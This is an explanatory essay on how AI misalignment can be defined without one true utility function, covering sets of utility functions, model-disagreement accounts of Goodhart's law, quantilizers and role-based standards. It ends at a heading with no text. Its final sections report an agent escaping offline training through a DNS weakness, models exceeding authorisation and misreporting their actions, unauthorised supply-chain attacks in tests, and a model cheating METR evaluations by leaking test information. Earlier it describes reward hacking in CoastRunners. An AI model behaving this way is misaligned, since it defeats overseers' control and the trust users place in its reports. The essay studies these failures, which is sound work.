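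Which outcomes count as misaligned depends on the baseline. Neth distinguishes the utility lost relative to the best feasible state from the utility lost relative to the status quo. If we used the best available score in each column as the baseline (10, 8 and 7), every outcome in the table would count as misaligned under the strict standard, because none is best under all three functions. Under the lenient standard, b and d would not count as misaligned, but a, the bus service, would, because it falls short of the best score under every function. Yet a is an improvement on the status quo under every acceptable function.

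The baseline also has to stay fixed at the state in which the AI began. Suppose the AI first brings about b, which is acceptable under the lenient standard, and then moves the town to a state that scores 4, 4 and 4. The second step is also acceptable under that standard, because it improves on b under V2. Yet the town ends up worse off than it started under every function. This can't happen under the strict standard, because if no function's value falls at any step, none can be lower at the end.

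An outcome that scores 5, 5 and 4 is worse than the status quo by the rule of agreement, because one function scores it lower and none scores it higher. It still passes the lenient standard, because the other two functions score it the same as the status quo. For the same reason, A must not contain a constant function, which gives every outcome the same score. Adding one would not change any comparison in the multi-utility representation, but every outcome would then pass the lenient standard.

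### Catastrophes and ordinary trade-offs

For the worst outcomes, a set can serve most of the purposes people wanted V for. We can see, without deciding how many jobs a meadow is worth, that poisoning the residents is worse than leaving the town alone. Even people who disagree about almost every policy can agree on that, so a developer who mainly wants to avoid catastrophe may not need to settle their disagreements. Kovarik and colleagues' standard of human extinction works similarly, but A also covers outcomes in which people survive yet are worse off according to every acceptable function.

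The drawback of using a set of functions appears in less extreme cases, where it can leave several outcomes to choose from. In the table, outcomes a, b and d are all undominated, meaning that no alternative to any of them is at least as good under every function and better under at least one. The system still has to choose. *The Specification Trap* lists three ways of picking from the undominated options and objects to all of them. Weighing the functions against one another brings back a single scale. Choosing arbitrarily gives up the claim that the choice reflects anyone's values. Asking a person each time takes more human judgement than a widely used system could get.

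A version of this arises in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, which models an AI assisting a person who has several utilities. The payoff has to be a vector with one number for each utility, and in general no action maximizes all the numbers at once.

This objection is stronger against using A to choose actions than against using it to define misalignment. A doctor can know that a treatment is harmful without knowing which of several harmless treatments is best. The strict standard does help with the choice in the table, because only the bus service passes. But without that option, the system could only keep the town as it is.

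That is a serious limitation, since most large decisions make something worse by somebody's reasonable standard. The strict standard also favours the status quo. It forbids a town at b from moving to d, because V1 and V3 rank d lower, and a town at d from moving to b, because V2 ranks b lower. The lenient standard permits too much. It allows b however bad the factories are for the countryside, as long as some acceptable function gives the money enough weight to outweigh the damage.

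Comparing the result with the status quo can also make a system count as misaligned because of things it didn't do. Neth notes that true utility may fall because of a natural disaster or another agent's interference even while proxy optimisation is doing good. If a flood leaves the town at 3, 3 and 3, an AI that kept the damage from being worse is misaligned by both standards. One could instead compare the result with what would have happened without the AI, but that is much harder to establish.

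### The objection that there would be no alignment problem

A more basic objection comes from the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (Wentworth, 2024). In the post, alignment researcher John Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic about AI, to whether an AI's concepts will resemble human ones. Steiner's comment compares people to a thermostat. We can say that a thermostat wants the temperature to match its setting, but we can equally say that it wants this only for its sensor, or for the room, or for the whole world. If it breaks, we can say either that it has changed its mind or that it would want someone to repair it.

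Steiner wrote that we are to a superintelligent AI what a thermostat is to us. We can use a thermostat without deciding what it wants, and the AI could similarly predict people and talk to them without settling on any one account of what they want. To work out how to help them, it would need extra assumptions about how to interpret them.

A commenter replied that the comparison fails because nothing determines which imaginary situations would satisfy a thermostat, so the concept of a goal doesn't apply to it. Our goals, by contrast, rule out some things and require others, even if many are neutral. The commenter also doubted that extra assumptions could be relevant, comparing them to God declaring murder good, which wouldn't make it good.

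Steiner answered that it is easy to say what a goal requires but hard to say what a person's goal is. He cited the driver who risks death on the way to work, and added that he sometimes deliberately does things that make him "a different person", such as moving to a new city and making new friends. The commenter accepted that people's goals are complicated but thought there was still a fact about what someone wants overall, and that a superintelligent AI could grasp it at least as well as other people do. Steiner was not persuaded, because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

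The commenter then objected that if there is no fact about what you want overall, there is no fact about whether an AI is aligned with you, and so there is no alignment problem. The commenter added that a limit on what outsiders can infer doesn't show that the values don't exist. Steiner responded to the first point by referring the commenter to his series on reducing Goodhart, so the thread doesn't contain a full answer.

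Some philosophers' account of vague words suggests one. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet a man with no hair is bald. On this account, a sentence containing a vague word is true if it would be true wherever we could reasonably draw the line. "He is bald" is then true of a man with no hair, false of a man with a full head of hair, and neither true nor false of some men in between.

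We can treat "worse than the status quo" in the same way, with the functions in A as the reasonable places to draw the line. The phrase is true of c, because it holds under every function, and false of a. It is neither true nor false of b and d, and the commenter is right that there is no fact about whether a system that produces them is aligned. But c is enough for there to be an alignment problem. The objection concludes that there is no problem because there is no complete ranking, which follows only if a lack of an answer in some cases means there is no answer in any.

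The commenter's description of people fits this reply. If some things are incompatible with a person's goals and many others are neutral, there are facts about the incompatible things whether or not anything ranks the neutral ones. This assumes much less than a true utility function, and Steiner, who accepts that people have values in the ordinary sense, need not deny it. Part of the dispute is about whether "overall" means a verdict on every possible outcome or only on the clear ones.

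The reply works only if A leaves some functions out. Suppose A contained every function compatible with a person's behaviour when we assume nothing about how rational they are. For each V, it would also contain −V, which reverses V's rankings. No result could then be worse than the status quo under every function, so nothing would count as misaligned under the lenient standard. Under the strict standard, any result that at least one function ranked above or below the status quo would count as misaligned. There would be no clear cases of misalignment, and the commenter's conclusion would follow.

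### Who decides which functions belong

Once we know which gambles a single person definitely finds at least as good as which others, the multi-utility theorem fixes A, apart from the harmless additions described above. But people disagree about what those preferences are, so we still have to decide what belongs in A. For example, whether the driver definitely prefers survival to convenience depends on whether we count the driving as a mistake. In Steiner's example of moving to another city, we also have to decide whether A contains the person's values from before the move, after it, or both. If A contains values that people acquire later, an AI could get a better assessment by changing what people want.

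The way data is collected can settle this decision without anyone noticing. An analyst who fits one function to forced choices in effect reduces A to a single member. The strict and lenient standards then always agree, but only because the procedure hides the cases where they would differ.

Adding a function to A can only make the strict standard harder to pass and the lenient standard harder to fail. A resident who thinks the world would be better without people might have a function V4 that gives the status quo 5, the bus service 4 and the poisoned water supply 6. With V4 in A, the bus service fails the strict standard and the poisoning passes the lenient one. So the verdict on catastrophe, the best argument for using a set, depends on someone having the authority to keep V4 out of A.

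Most people would readily exclude V4 because they think it is wrong about what matters, but that is a judgement about values, and they would be much less comfortable with other exclusions. If each resident contributes one function, the strict standard gives every resident a veto. To avoid this, the town could condemn an outcome only when it scores below the status quo on, say, a tenth of the residents' functions. The town would still have to decide whether children, future residents and people downstream count as residents.

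Even a threshold like "nine out of ten functions" makes no sense when A contains one person's competing readings. We can add any number of mixtures of V1 and V2 to A without changing the preferences it represents, but doing so can change whether the threshold is met.

The set A can also be too narrow because everyone involved overlooked something. Neth makes this point about optimising several proxies together, since all of them may miss a feature that matters if nobody can measure it. Similarly, if the people who compile A never think about the town's groundwater, an outcome that ruins it can pass the strict standard.

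Requiring agreement across every acceptable version of A is equivalent to combining those versions into one larger set and applying the same standard to it. Treating the membership of A as unsettled as well therefore does not avoid the decision, because somebody still has to say which versions are acceptable. The larger the combined set gets, the fewer outcomes its members agree about.

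## Defining misalignment by comparing models of the same person

In *Reducing Goodhart*, the series that began with his 2021 introduction, Charlie Steiner imagines an AI that builds many models of a person, each of which attributes some preferences to them. A model is more reasonable if it helps to predict the person and interprets them as they would want to be understood. Under Steiner's definition, which doesn't refer to V, the AI misbehaves when it makes the world very good according to one model and bad according to others that are just as reasonable.

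Unlike the functions in the acceptable set, a model also doesn't have to rank everything that could happen. Steiner compares a preference to the ideal gas law, a regularity that is useful only under certain conditions.

### Preferences that help to predict someone

Suppose Maria prefers two bananas to one. Steiner calls this preference competent if an observer can predict her well in many situations by treating her as an agent who wants two bananas. The preference would be incompetent if her answer changed with the wording of the question or the order in which she read the arguments, and if attributing the preference to her explained nothing else about her. This would be true even if she sincerely said she had the preference.

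One measure of competence he suggests is the number of bits a model saves in predicting the person over some period, minus the number of bits it takes to describe the model. Suppose an observer predicts 1,000 of Maria's choices between two options. With no model, recording each choice takes one bit. With a model that gives one option a 90 per cent probability each time, and is right 90 per cent of the time, a choice takes about 0.47 bits on average, so the model saves about 530 bits. If it takes 50 bits to describe, its competence is about 480. A model that gives one option a 55 per cent probability, and is right 55 per cent of the time, saves only about 7 bits. If it also takes 50 bits to describe, its competence is about −43, and the observer does better without it.

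Competence measures how useful a preference is to the observer, not how much it matters to Maria. She may be consistent about bananas and confused about what she owes her parents, and still care far more about her parents. Steiner accepts this, but he doubts that a preference with almost no predictive value can be very important. Competence also doesn't depend on whether she gets what she wants. Even if she has had one banana a day all her life, the hypothesis that she wants two may still best explain her reactions.

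The best predictor of a person might contain nothing that looks like a preference, so Steiner considers only "agent-shaped" models, in which something plays the role of preferences. The models also need to have roughly human limitations. Some physically possible sequence of actions would presumably cure cancer, and if a model included it among Maria's options, her not taking it would imply that she prefers cancer to continue. For now, Steiner relies on common sense to determine which actions are available. He warns readers to look out for steps in his account that require "magic", meaning something that ought to be possible but that nobody knows how to do.

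Competent preferences often conflict. Someone can want bacon and also want to stay slim, and both desires help to predict what they eat. Every possible future violates some competent preference, so an AI can't avoid violating them all. But sometimes all the evidence favours one preference over its opposite. We predict Kelly's trainers much better if we suppose they want a clean pool than if we suppose they want one full of small pieces of rubbish. Steiner calls their desire for a clean pool a one-sided competent preference, and violating such a preference is the most obvious way for an AI to misbehave.

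His main AI example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI trained an AI to play, with the score as its reward. The AI learned to drive in a circle and collect the same three power-ups over and over. The boat crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but its score was high. The programmers' choice to reward the score is some evidence that they wanted this, but a model in which they wanted the boat to win the race and misjudged what the AI would do explains their behavior far better.

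We could have reached the same verdict more easily by assuming that the programmers had a V that put winning first. Steiner concedes this in the last post of the series, *Goodhart* (subtitled "Endgame"), where he says that in most of the familiar examples people were wrong about what optimising the proxy would do, and that assuming true values handles these cases well. So CoastRunners gives no reason to prefer his definition to the usual one.

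The same method works in the Atari game Breakout, where an AI that maximises the score plays skilfully, even when it is far better than human players. The score isn't exactly what people want. Bricks further back are worth more points, so the AI tends to hit them first, even if a person watching would rather it finished the round quickly. But the game is too small to contain a perverse solution. Steiner doesn't expect the method to work for complicated systems acting in the real world.

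### Preferences about being modelled

The two definitions lead to different judgements when people don't clearly favour one result. Suppose people's moral intuitions about some question are evenly split, and an AI settles it by choosing whichever answer leads to more paperclips. Steiner thinks this is bad behaviour, though it is hard to say what is wrong with the answer itself. If every available answer improves on the status quo under every acceptable function, neither the strict nor the lenient standard rules out the AI's choice. The AI has still violated a preference about how to settle hard choices.

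A meta-preference is a preference about how one's own preferences should be inferred, weighed or reconciled. For example, someone may want others to treat their gambling as an addiction rather than a wish.

Steiner, for example, says that he likes dancing and that he likes the taste of sugar, but these statements rely on different models of him. In the first, his day consists of activities such as dancing, playing computer games and taking the bus. In the second, it consists of brief sensations such as tasting sugar, touching sandpaper or stretching his back. An AI that satisfied only the preferences in the second model would keep him at home eating sugar continually, which he considers an obvious mistake.

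We could try to avoid the conflict by building one more detailed model that includes both preferences and a rule for trading them off. But Steiner doesn't want an AI to model him in the greatest possible detail. A complete physical description would predict him perfectly, and the only preference we could infer from it is that he wanted whatever he did. Someone has to choose how much detail to use, and he thinks his own wishes about this should count.

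One reader suggested leaving out the models and saying that a person has many preferences, which sometimes conflict. In the trolley problem, for example, a person must decide whether to kill one stranger to save several, so the wish to save lives conflicts with the wish not to kill. Steiner was happy with the rephrasing but warned against picturing the preferences as small agents that bargain with each other. He had in mind something like ten thousand overlapping patterns, whereas people who talk about "subagents" usually mean a couple of dozen distinct ones.

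Meta-preferences matter most when people can't judge the result. In one experiment that Steiner cites, people trained a robot to pick up a ball by rating its attempts, and it fooled them by putting its hand between the ball and the camera. This violates a one-sided preference, because the raters would have objected if they had seen the attempt from the side. If developers patched the system against all such tricks, it could still propose something so unusual that similar people would disagree about it depending on which books they read first. They would have no competent preference against the proposal, but many would distrust it.

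Steiner thinks people distrust an obscure proposal because they don't believe the system has interpreted them in the way they want. He rejects the explanation that a good adviser would serve their true values even with an obscure proposal, while a bad one would not, because it reintroduces V, their true values. He couldn't properly evaluate a plan by the chess champion Garry Kasparov either, although his own preference for winning is perfectly competent. In both cases, trust in the plan depends on trust in whoever produced it.

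### Goodhart's law with models in place of V

Steiner gets Relative Goodhart by replacing the proxy in the usual Goodhart's law with one model of a person, and V with other reasonable models of that person, especially those that people find obvious when they reason in words. All four of Garrabrant's mechanisms still apply.

Suppose an app orders dinner for someone and has two models of her tastes. The plate model counts a meal as liked if she finishes it. The morning model uses what she says about the meal the next day. The models usually agree, and neither is the truth about what she likes. The app orders whatever scores highest on the plate model.

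- Regressional: some of a meal's plate score comes from qualities that both models pick up, and some comes from things that affect only whether she finishes, such as having skipped lunch on the day she tried it. Picking the highest plate score selects for both, so the morning model will usually give the chosen meal a lower rating.
- Extremal: the very highest plate scores go to meals unlike any she has eaten, such as a dish engineered from sugar, salt and fat. The models' agreement about ordinary dinners is no guide to what she would say about this one.
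- Causal: the models agree because enjoying a meal makes her both finish it and praise it. The app can get her to finish by ordering half portions, which won't make her praise the food.
- Adversarial: a restaurant learns that the app counts clean plates and shrinks its portions to win more orders.

The app can compute how much the plate model differs from the morning model if they are on a common scale, but the difference doesn't show which model is wrong. We could just as well maximise the morning score and use clean plates as the check. This brings Goodhart's law closer to Charles Goodhart's original version, which didn't include a true goal either.

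It also means that a gap between two models isn't automatically harmful. Steiner needs the further premise that people want to stay where reasonable models of them roughly agree, a region he calls the domain of validity of their preferences. He thinks the notion of human preferences breaks down outside this region, so we won't find a wonderful world there that our models are too crude to appreciate.

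The practical advantage is that an AI can check for disagreement between models before it acts. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that under strong optimisation, the developer's utility plausibly starts to fall as the proxy rises, and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. It therefore recommends a principled limit on optimisation. The AI has no access to that utility function, but it does have access to its own models, and Steiner writes that when we compare models with other models, "nothing there is unknowable".

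A reader of the series proposed training several models from different random starting points and treating situations where they agree as safe to explore. This is too optimistic, because models trained on the same data can agree by making the same mistaken assumption. For example, if they all treat prices inflated by anchoring as what the person wants to pay, they will agree that the person wants to overpay.

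### The strange meal

When models disagree, an AI needs some way to combine them. In Steiner's example, an AI has ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a strange meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. Suppose an ordinary meal is also available, and all ten models rate it 8.

| How the AI combines the ten ratings | Strange meal | Ordinary meal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
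| Mean | 101.8 | 8 | Strange |
| Median | 2 | 8 | Ordinary |
| Minimum | 2 | 8 | Ordinary |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −197.6 | 8 | Ordinary |

According to Steiner, whether to average the models or be cautious depends on whether one of them is true. If exactly one is true and each is equally likely to be it, the meal has a one in ten chance of being worth 1,000. Its expected utility is then 101.8, and the diner should eat it. The risk gives her no further reason to refuse, because utilities derived from her preferences over gambles already include her attitude to risk. If none of the models is true, there is no such chance, and 101.8 is only the average of ten descriptions of her. Steiner would then give more weight to the pessimistic models or penalise disagreement between models.

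The claim about averaging is ordinary decision theory, but the claim about caution needs more support. If no model is true, averaging loses its usual justification, but that doesn't make pessimism correct, since a more adventurous diner could give extra weight to the optimistic model. Steiner presents the caution as a meta-preference of his own. Most people probably share this preference when the meal is bad according to nine models out of ten, but it doesn't follow from there being no V.

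The example also assumes that all ten models use the same scale. Suppose we divide the tenth model's ratings by 100, which changes none of the preferences it represents. It now gives the strange meal 10 and the ordinary meal 0.08. Both results reverse, since the ordinary meal now has the higher mean (7.2 to 2.8) and the strange meal has the higher minimum (2 to 0.08). So even the cautious rule can favor the strange meal if the scales are arbitrary. Steiner lists comparing preferences across models as an open problem.

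One way around this is to use only rankings. Nine of the ten models rank the ordinary meal higher, and rescaling can't change that. Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that people don't make everyday choices using a universal scale of value. They argue that people can compare options only with respect to some more specific value, which may reflect their current goals or state, and that a theory of choice without a common scale has to be based on ranks. But rankings can fail to produce a winner. Suppose one model ranks soup first, then curry, then salad; a second ranks curry first, then salad, then soup; and a third ranks salad first, then soup, then curry. Soup then beats curry, curry beats salad, and salad beats soup, each by two models to one.

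### Would a careful believer in V behave any differently?

Someone who believes in V can reply that they would also be cautious about the strange meal. If the meal's value is a definite but unknown quantity, a Bayesian (someone who assigns probabilities to the possibilities and updates them on evidence) can correct for errors in estimating it. Statistical treatments of Goodhart's law generally start from this view. For instance, Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* begins with a statistical relationship between two random variables and classifies the causes of Goodhart problems from there.

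The relevant error is the optimiser's curse. When we estimate the value of many options and pick the highest, that estimate is on average too high, because overestimated options are more likely to be picked. A reader of Steiner's series pointed out that, as with regressional Goodhart, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice if all the estimates are equally noisy. Steiner agreed, but said that in practice the noise varies. Models fitted to the same data agree near the data but can diverge far from it, so correcting for the curse means staying close to the data.

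To see how, suppose that the true values of meals are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a variance of 4, and that the errors are normally distributed too. The best estimate after correction is

5 + 4/(4 + error variance) × (raw estimate − 5).

A familiar meal has a raw estimate of 8 with an error variance of 1, so the Bayesian's adjusted estimate is 7.4. A strange meal has a raw estimate of 12 with an error variance of 36, so its adjusted estimate is 5.7. The Bayesian picks the familiar meal despite its lower raw estimate. If both error variances were 1, the strange meal's adjusted estimate would be 10.6, and the Bayesian would pick it instead.

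Averaging looks so bad in Steiner's ten-model example because the example gives an absurd model a tenth of the probability. If that model has probability p, the strange meal beats the ordinary one only when 1,000p + 2(1 − p) > 8, or when p is above about 0.6 per cent. A Bayesian who finds a rating of 1,000 out of 10 ridiculous can easily give the model a lower probability than that. So Steiner goes too far when he says that talk of domains of validity would make no sense if one model were the true one, because a believer in V also has good reason to stay near familiar cases. We therefore can't tell from an AI's caution alone which view its designers held.

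The Bayesian's approach still differs from Steiner's. If the tenth model's rating were a billion, the Bayesian would turn the meal down only if p were below about six in a billion, while the median would still be 2. The Bayesian also expects the disagreement to shrink with more evidence, and would value finding out which model is right. Steiner thinks some disagreement would remain even if we knew everything about the diner's brain. In those cases the Bayesian would keep averaging the models' ratings, while Steiner would want the AI to avoid such situations.

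### Choosing at random from the better options

A quantilizer is a system designed to optimise less. It starts from a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those people might come up with, ranks them by U, and picks at random from, say, the top 1 per cent. Steiner describes two protections. The system stays among the kinds of plan for which U used to be a reasonable guide, and because it picks at random, it doesn't seek out the plan with the most misleading score.

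Restricting the choice to the top 1 per cent makes any plan at most 100 times as likely to be chosen. If one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous, the quantilizer will choose a disastrous one at most once in 10,000 times. This calculation doesn't use V, so it holds for every model of the person at once, as long as disastrous plans are rare enough among ordinary ones by each model's standard.

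The same factor of 100 also limits what the system can achieve. If one ordinary plan in a billion would cure a disease, the quantilizer will find such a plan at most once in ten million attempts. Steiner says that a random choice from the top 20 per cent, or even the top 1 per cent, is pretty bad compared with the optimisation needed for problems that people find hard. The protection also weakens when the system chooses repeatedly. If it picks ten steps in a row, each from the top 1 per cent, a particular sequence can become 100^10 times as likely as it ordinarily would be, so the limit is no longer useful.

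Proposals for AI systems that avoid side effects or avoid gaining power also keep the world near familiar conditions, but *Goodhart* points out that they barely address bad outcomes within those conditions. They can't easily leave meta-preferences to another component, because people have preferences about how the whole system works. Steiner is more hopeful about an AI that imitates human reasoning but runs faster and for longer. He argues that this doesn't put V inside the machine, because there is no V to put in. He adds that somebody still has to decide what makes one piece of reasoning better than another, which is a question about meta-preferences.

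### Which models count as reasonable

A model's competence doesn't determine whether it is reasonable. The model of Alice the poker player that reverses all her desires predicts the same actions as the sensible model and is barely longer, so it is almost as competent. Steiner has to exclude it by restricting what counts as agent-shaped, and that restriction is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

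He doesn't claim to have deduced it from observation. In *Goodhart*, he says it is "expected and okay" for people to want an AI to reason about them in a particular way, without a deep justification. A forum comment defending this view compares human values to fractions that approximate pi. There is no one true fraction, since 22/7 is easy to remember, 355/113 is more accurate, and which is better depends on what we need it for. Pi itself corresponds to the whole person, and the fractions correspond to simplified descriptions that mention values. A believer in V could answer that pi still exists, but this only means that the person exists, which isn't in dispute and doesn't tell us which description to use.

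So Steiner's definition requires a judgement about values, as the acceptable set does. People may find it easier to agree on this judgement, because it is about how to interpret people rather than which outcomes are good. The residents of a town could disagree about every development plan and still agree that their complaints shouldn't be read as signs of satisfaction.

Using meta-preferences for this judgement makes the definition circular, because an AI has to model someone before it can find out how they want to be modeled. Steiner admits this and says he finds it acceptable. Any method has to start somewhere, and even choosing to learn from humans rather than from the evolutionary process that produced them is part of the starting point.

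This circular test rules out some models, but not all the wrong ones. Suppose a heroin user says he wants to stop. An AI that starts by taking his statements seriously will learn that he wants it to treat his craving as an addiction, which supports its starting point. An AI that starts by treating his cravings as his real wishes and his statements as excuses will dismiss what he says about how to understand him, which also supports its starting point. An AI that took his statements seriously but still acted to satisfy his craving would fail by its own standard, but the AI that dismisses his statements would not.

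Feedback may not correct an AI's bad model of people. If a robot fetching coffee is about to run over a baby and sees people rush for its stop button, it can learn that it has misjudged them. But Steiner notes that an AI with a bad enough model will interpret people's reactions as confirming it, and that an AI with a good model will also see its expectations confirmed. Neither AI could therefore tell from its own observations whether its model was good.

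The advice to stay where models agree is hard to apply to new technology. A reader of *Goodhart* objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past, especially if we want AI systems to invent things. Steiner had said that he would trust a trustworthy AI to look at very strange situations and avoid them. The reader agreed that situations chosen for their strangeness are a serious problem, but avoiding them doesn't help when no familiar option is left.

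Part of the objection rests on treating "unfamiliar" as the same as "outside the domain of validity". Steiner's criterion is whether the models agree about a person's preferences. A vaccine may work in an entirely new way, and every reasonable model of a parent can still agree that she wants her child to be healthy. The models disagree about some other technologies. One of Steiner's examples is destructive uploading, which would copy a person's mind into a computer and destroy the brain in the process. Some reasonable models of a person might count this as survival and others as death. If the person is dying anyway, the models also disagree about how much the person would lose if an AI refused to offer uploading, so refusing doesn't return the AI to a situation where the models agree.

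## Defining misalignment by instructions, roles and written rules

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had designed the agent to work offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the agent reached the internet through a weakness in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

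The agent had no permission to go online, so we can call its visit to the chatbot misbehaviour without deciding whether the visit made the world better or worse. Yet if nobody came to harm, every function in an acceptable set might score the result at least as high as the status quo. This suggests judging a system by what people told or permitted it to do, instead of by the state of the world afterwards.

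### Preferences as evidence

The broadest argument for a standard of this kind comes from Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They reject three assumptions that they find in most alignment work:

- Preferences adequately represent human values.
- Human rationality consists in maximising the satisfaction of preferences.
- AI systems should be aligned with the preferences of one or more people.

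Against the first two, they argue that people construct preferences out of values, norms and reasons, that some of those values can't be put on a common scale, and that a rational person needn't maximise expected utility. Against the third, they argue that preferences change. Sometimes this happens because a person has learnt something, and an AI can reasonably aim at what that person would want if they were better informed. But preferences also change because people have few options and come to want less, or because their environment is oppressive or addictive, and then the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones.

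Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions in narrow settings. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they usually know how to trade price against quality, so one number can be enough. They object when developers extend such a function to a general assistant that helps someone for years.

They also reinterpret reinforcement learning from human feedback, which its practitioners usually describe as learning what people prefer. The people who rate a model's answers are mostly asked whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so a rater who privately enjoys a cruel joke can still mark it as harmful. On this reading, the ratings are evidence about a standard for assistants, and training aims at that standard rather than at any rater's utility function.

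They propose aligning each system with standards that suit its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't claim to be certain what someone wants, doesn't manipulate them, and refuses to harm others on their behalf. For the woman choosing between teaching and law, a good assistant would help her understand both careers and leave the decision to her. The assistant's role determines what it should do in her case, which a set of acceptable utility functions couldn't do.

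### Who agrees to the standard

When a system affects many people, the usual alternative is to add up their preferences. The technical argument for this is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person i has a utility function Vᵢ, that everyone holds the same beliefs, that the AI also maximises expected utility, and that it prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. Then the AI's function must be a weighted sum,

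V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ,

with weights that don't depend on the outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the premise that each person has such a function. They add that comparing one person's utility with another's needs a moral justification that utility theory can't supply.

They propose that the people affected by each kind of system negotiate standards for it. In one of their examples, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. If the majority decided, the copying would be allowed. A negotiated standard might instead give the copyright holders a veto, because they could reasonably reject a rule that ignored their claims.

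Negotiation can fail, and often never takes place. In those cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms that people would hypothetically agree on. This makes the proposal more practical but somewhat less independent of the earlier problems, because working out what people would agree to requires a model of those people and assumptions about which of their objections are mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think disagreement does little damage when a system affects hardly anyone but its owner. When a system could seriously harm others, they hope the parties will at least agree on minimal safety standards.

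### The standards OpenAI uses

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI writes that it trains its models to align with the document's principles, but that the models in use don't yet fully reflect them. The company aims to empower developers and users, prevent serious harm, and protect its "license to operate" from legal and reputational damage.

These aims can conflict, and the document handles conflicts with a chain of command. Instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models, or from users. OpenAI explains in an account of its approach that each instruction has an authority level, and that the model should put "the letter and spirit" of the higher one first. This often replaces the question of which result is better with the much easier question of who gave the instruction. The document provides only part of what Zhi-Xuan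 and colleagues want. It sets a standard for a role, but the company wrote it, one of its three aims protects the company, and people who never use the models may have had no say in it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model it is releasing, gives unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and circumvention of controls as examples of misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Its table of contents lists alignment sections on obeying restrictions, respecting warnings and not deceiving users. Most of these examples and topics concern permission or honesty. Data loss is an exception, since a user can authorise a deletion and still regret it.

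Even so, OpenAI treats some violations as more severe than others. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for "higher-severity" misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sorting violations by severity ranks them, though only roughly and only for this purpose.

Results also depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite ranking in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain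 attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The institute switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards for these runs, and the model may have suspected that it was in a simulation, so 29.2 per cent is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. The zero also doesn't show that the model reliably stays in scope. Six days after release, OpenAI added a note to the system card to say that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

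### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also criticised how the model reported its work to users. In some tests it continued without asking for permission, and in some it misreported its actions.

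Mint reports that the model had also improved by becoming less "lazy", meaning less inclined to slacken when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to choose between persistence and preventing unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. A system that stops at the first doubt will never exceed its authority, but it won't finish much work either. So a developer can't judge a model only by whether it stays within its authority, and must also decide how much unfinished work to accept for fewer violations. Instructions to the model can't settle that, but the developer can do so for one product without a general theory of what is good.

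OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had by then cut off its most capable systems' internet access and resumed training them. Cutting off access makes one kind of violation harder, whatever the model is inclined to do. The launch alone doesn't show that the new version would pass the tests its predecessor failed.

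### One model with three time horizons

The choice of standard can also change how capable a model appears. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon on software tasks (METR, 2026). This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time.

The model often cheated. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

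| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Counting cheating attempts as failures probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Excluding these attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes measures the ability to get a passing grade by any means, which is useful to someone worried about hacking but is weak evidence of how well the model would do at ordinary programming.

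METR's account of cheating relies on a standard beyond the score, but not on anyone's true values. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task "within the expected evaluation constraints". It thinks that the exact wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. A longer list of prohibitions might therefore have reduced the cheating, but METR would have needed to think of every trick in advance.

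### Why no list of rules is complete

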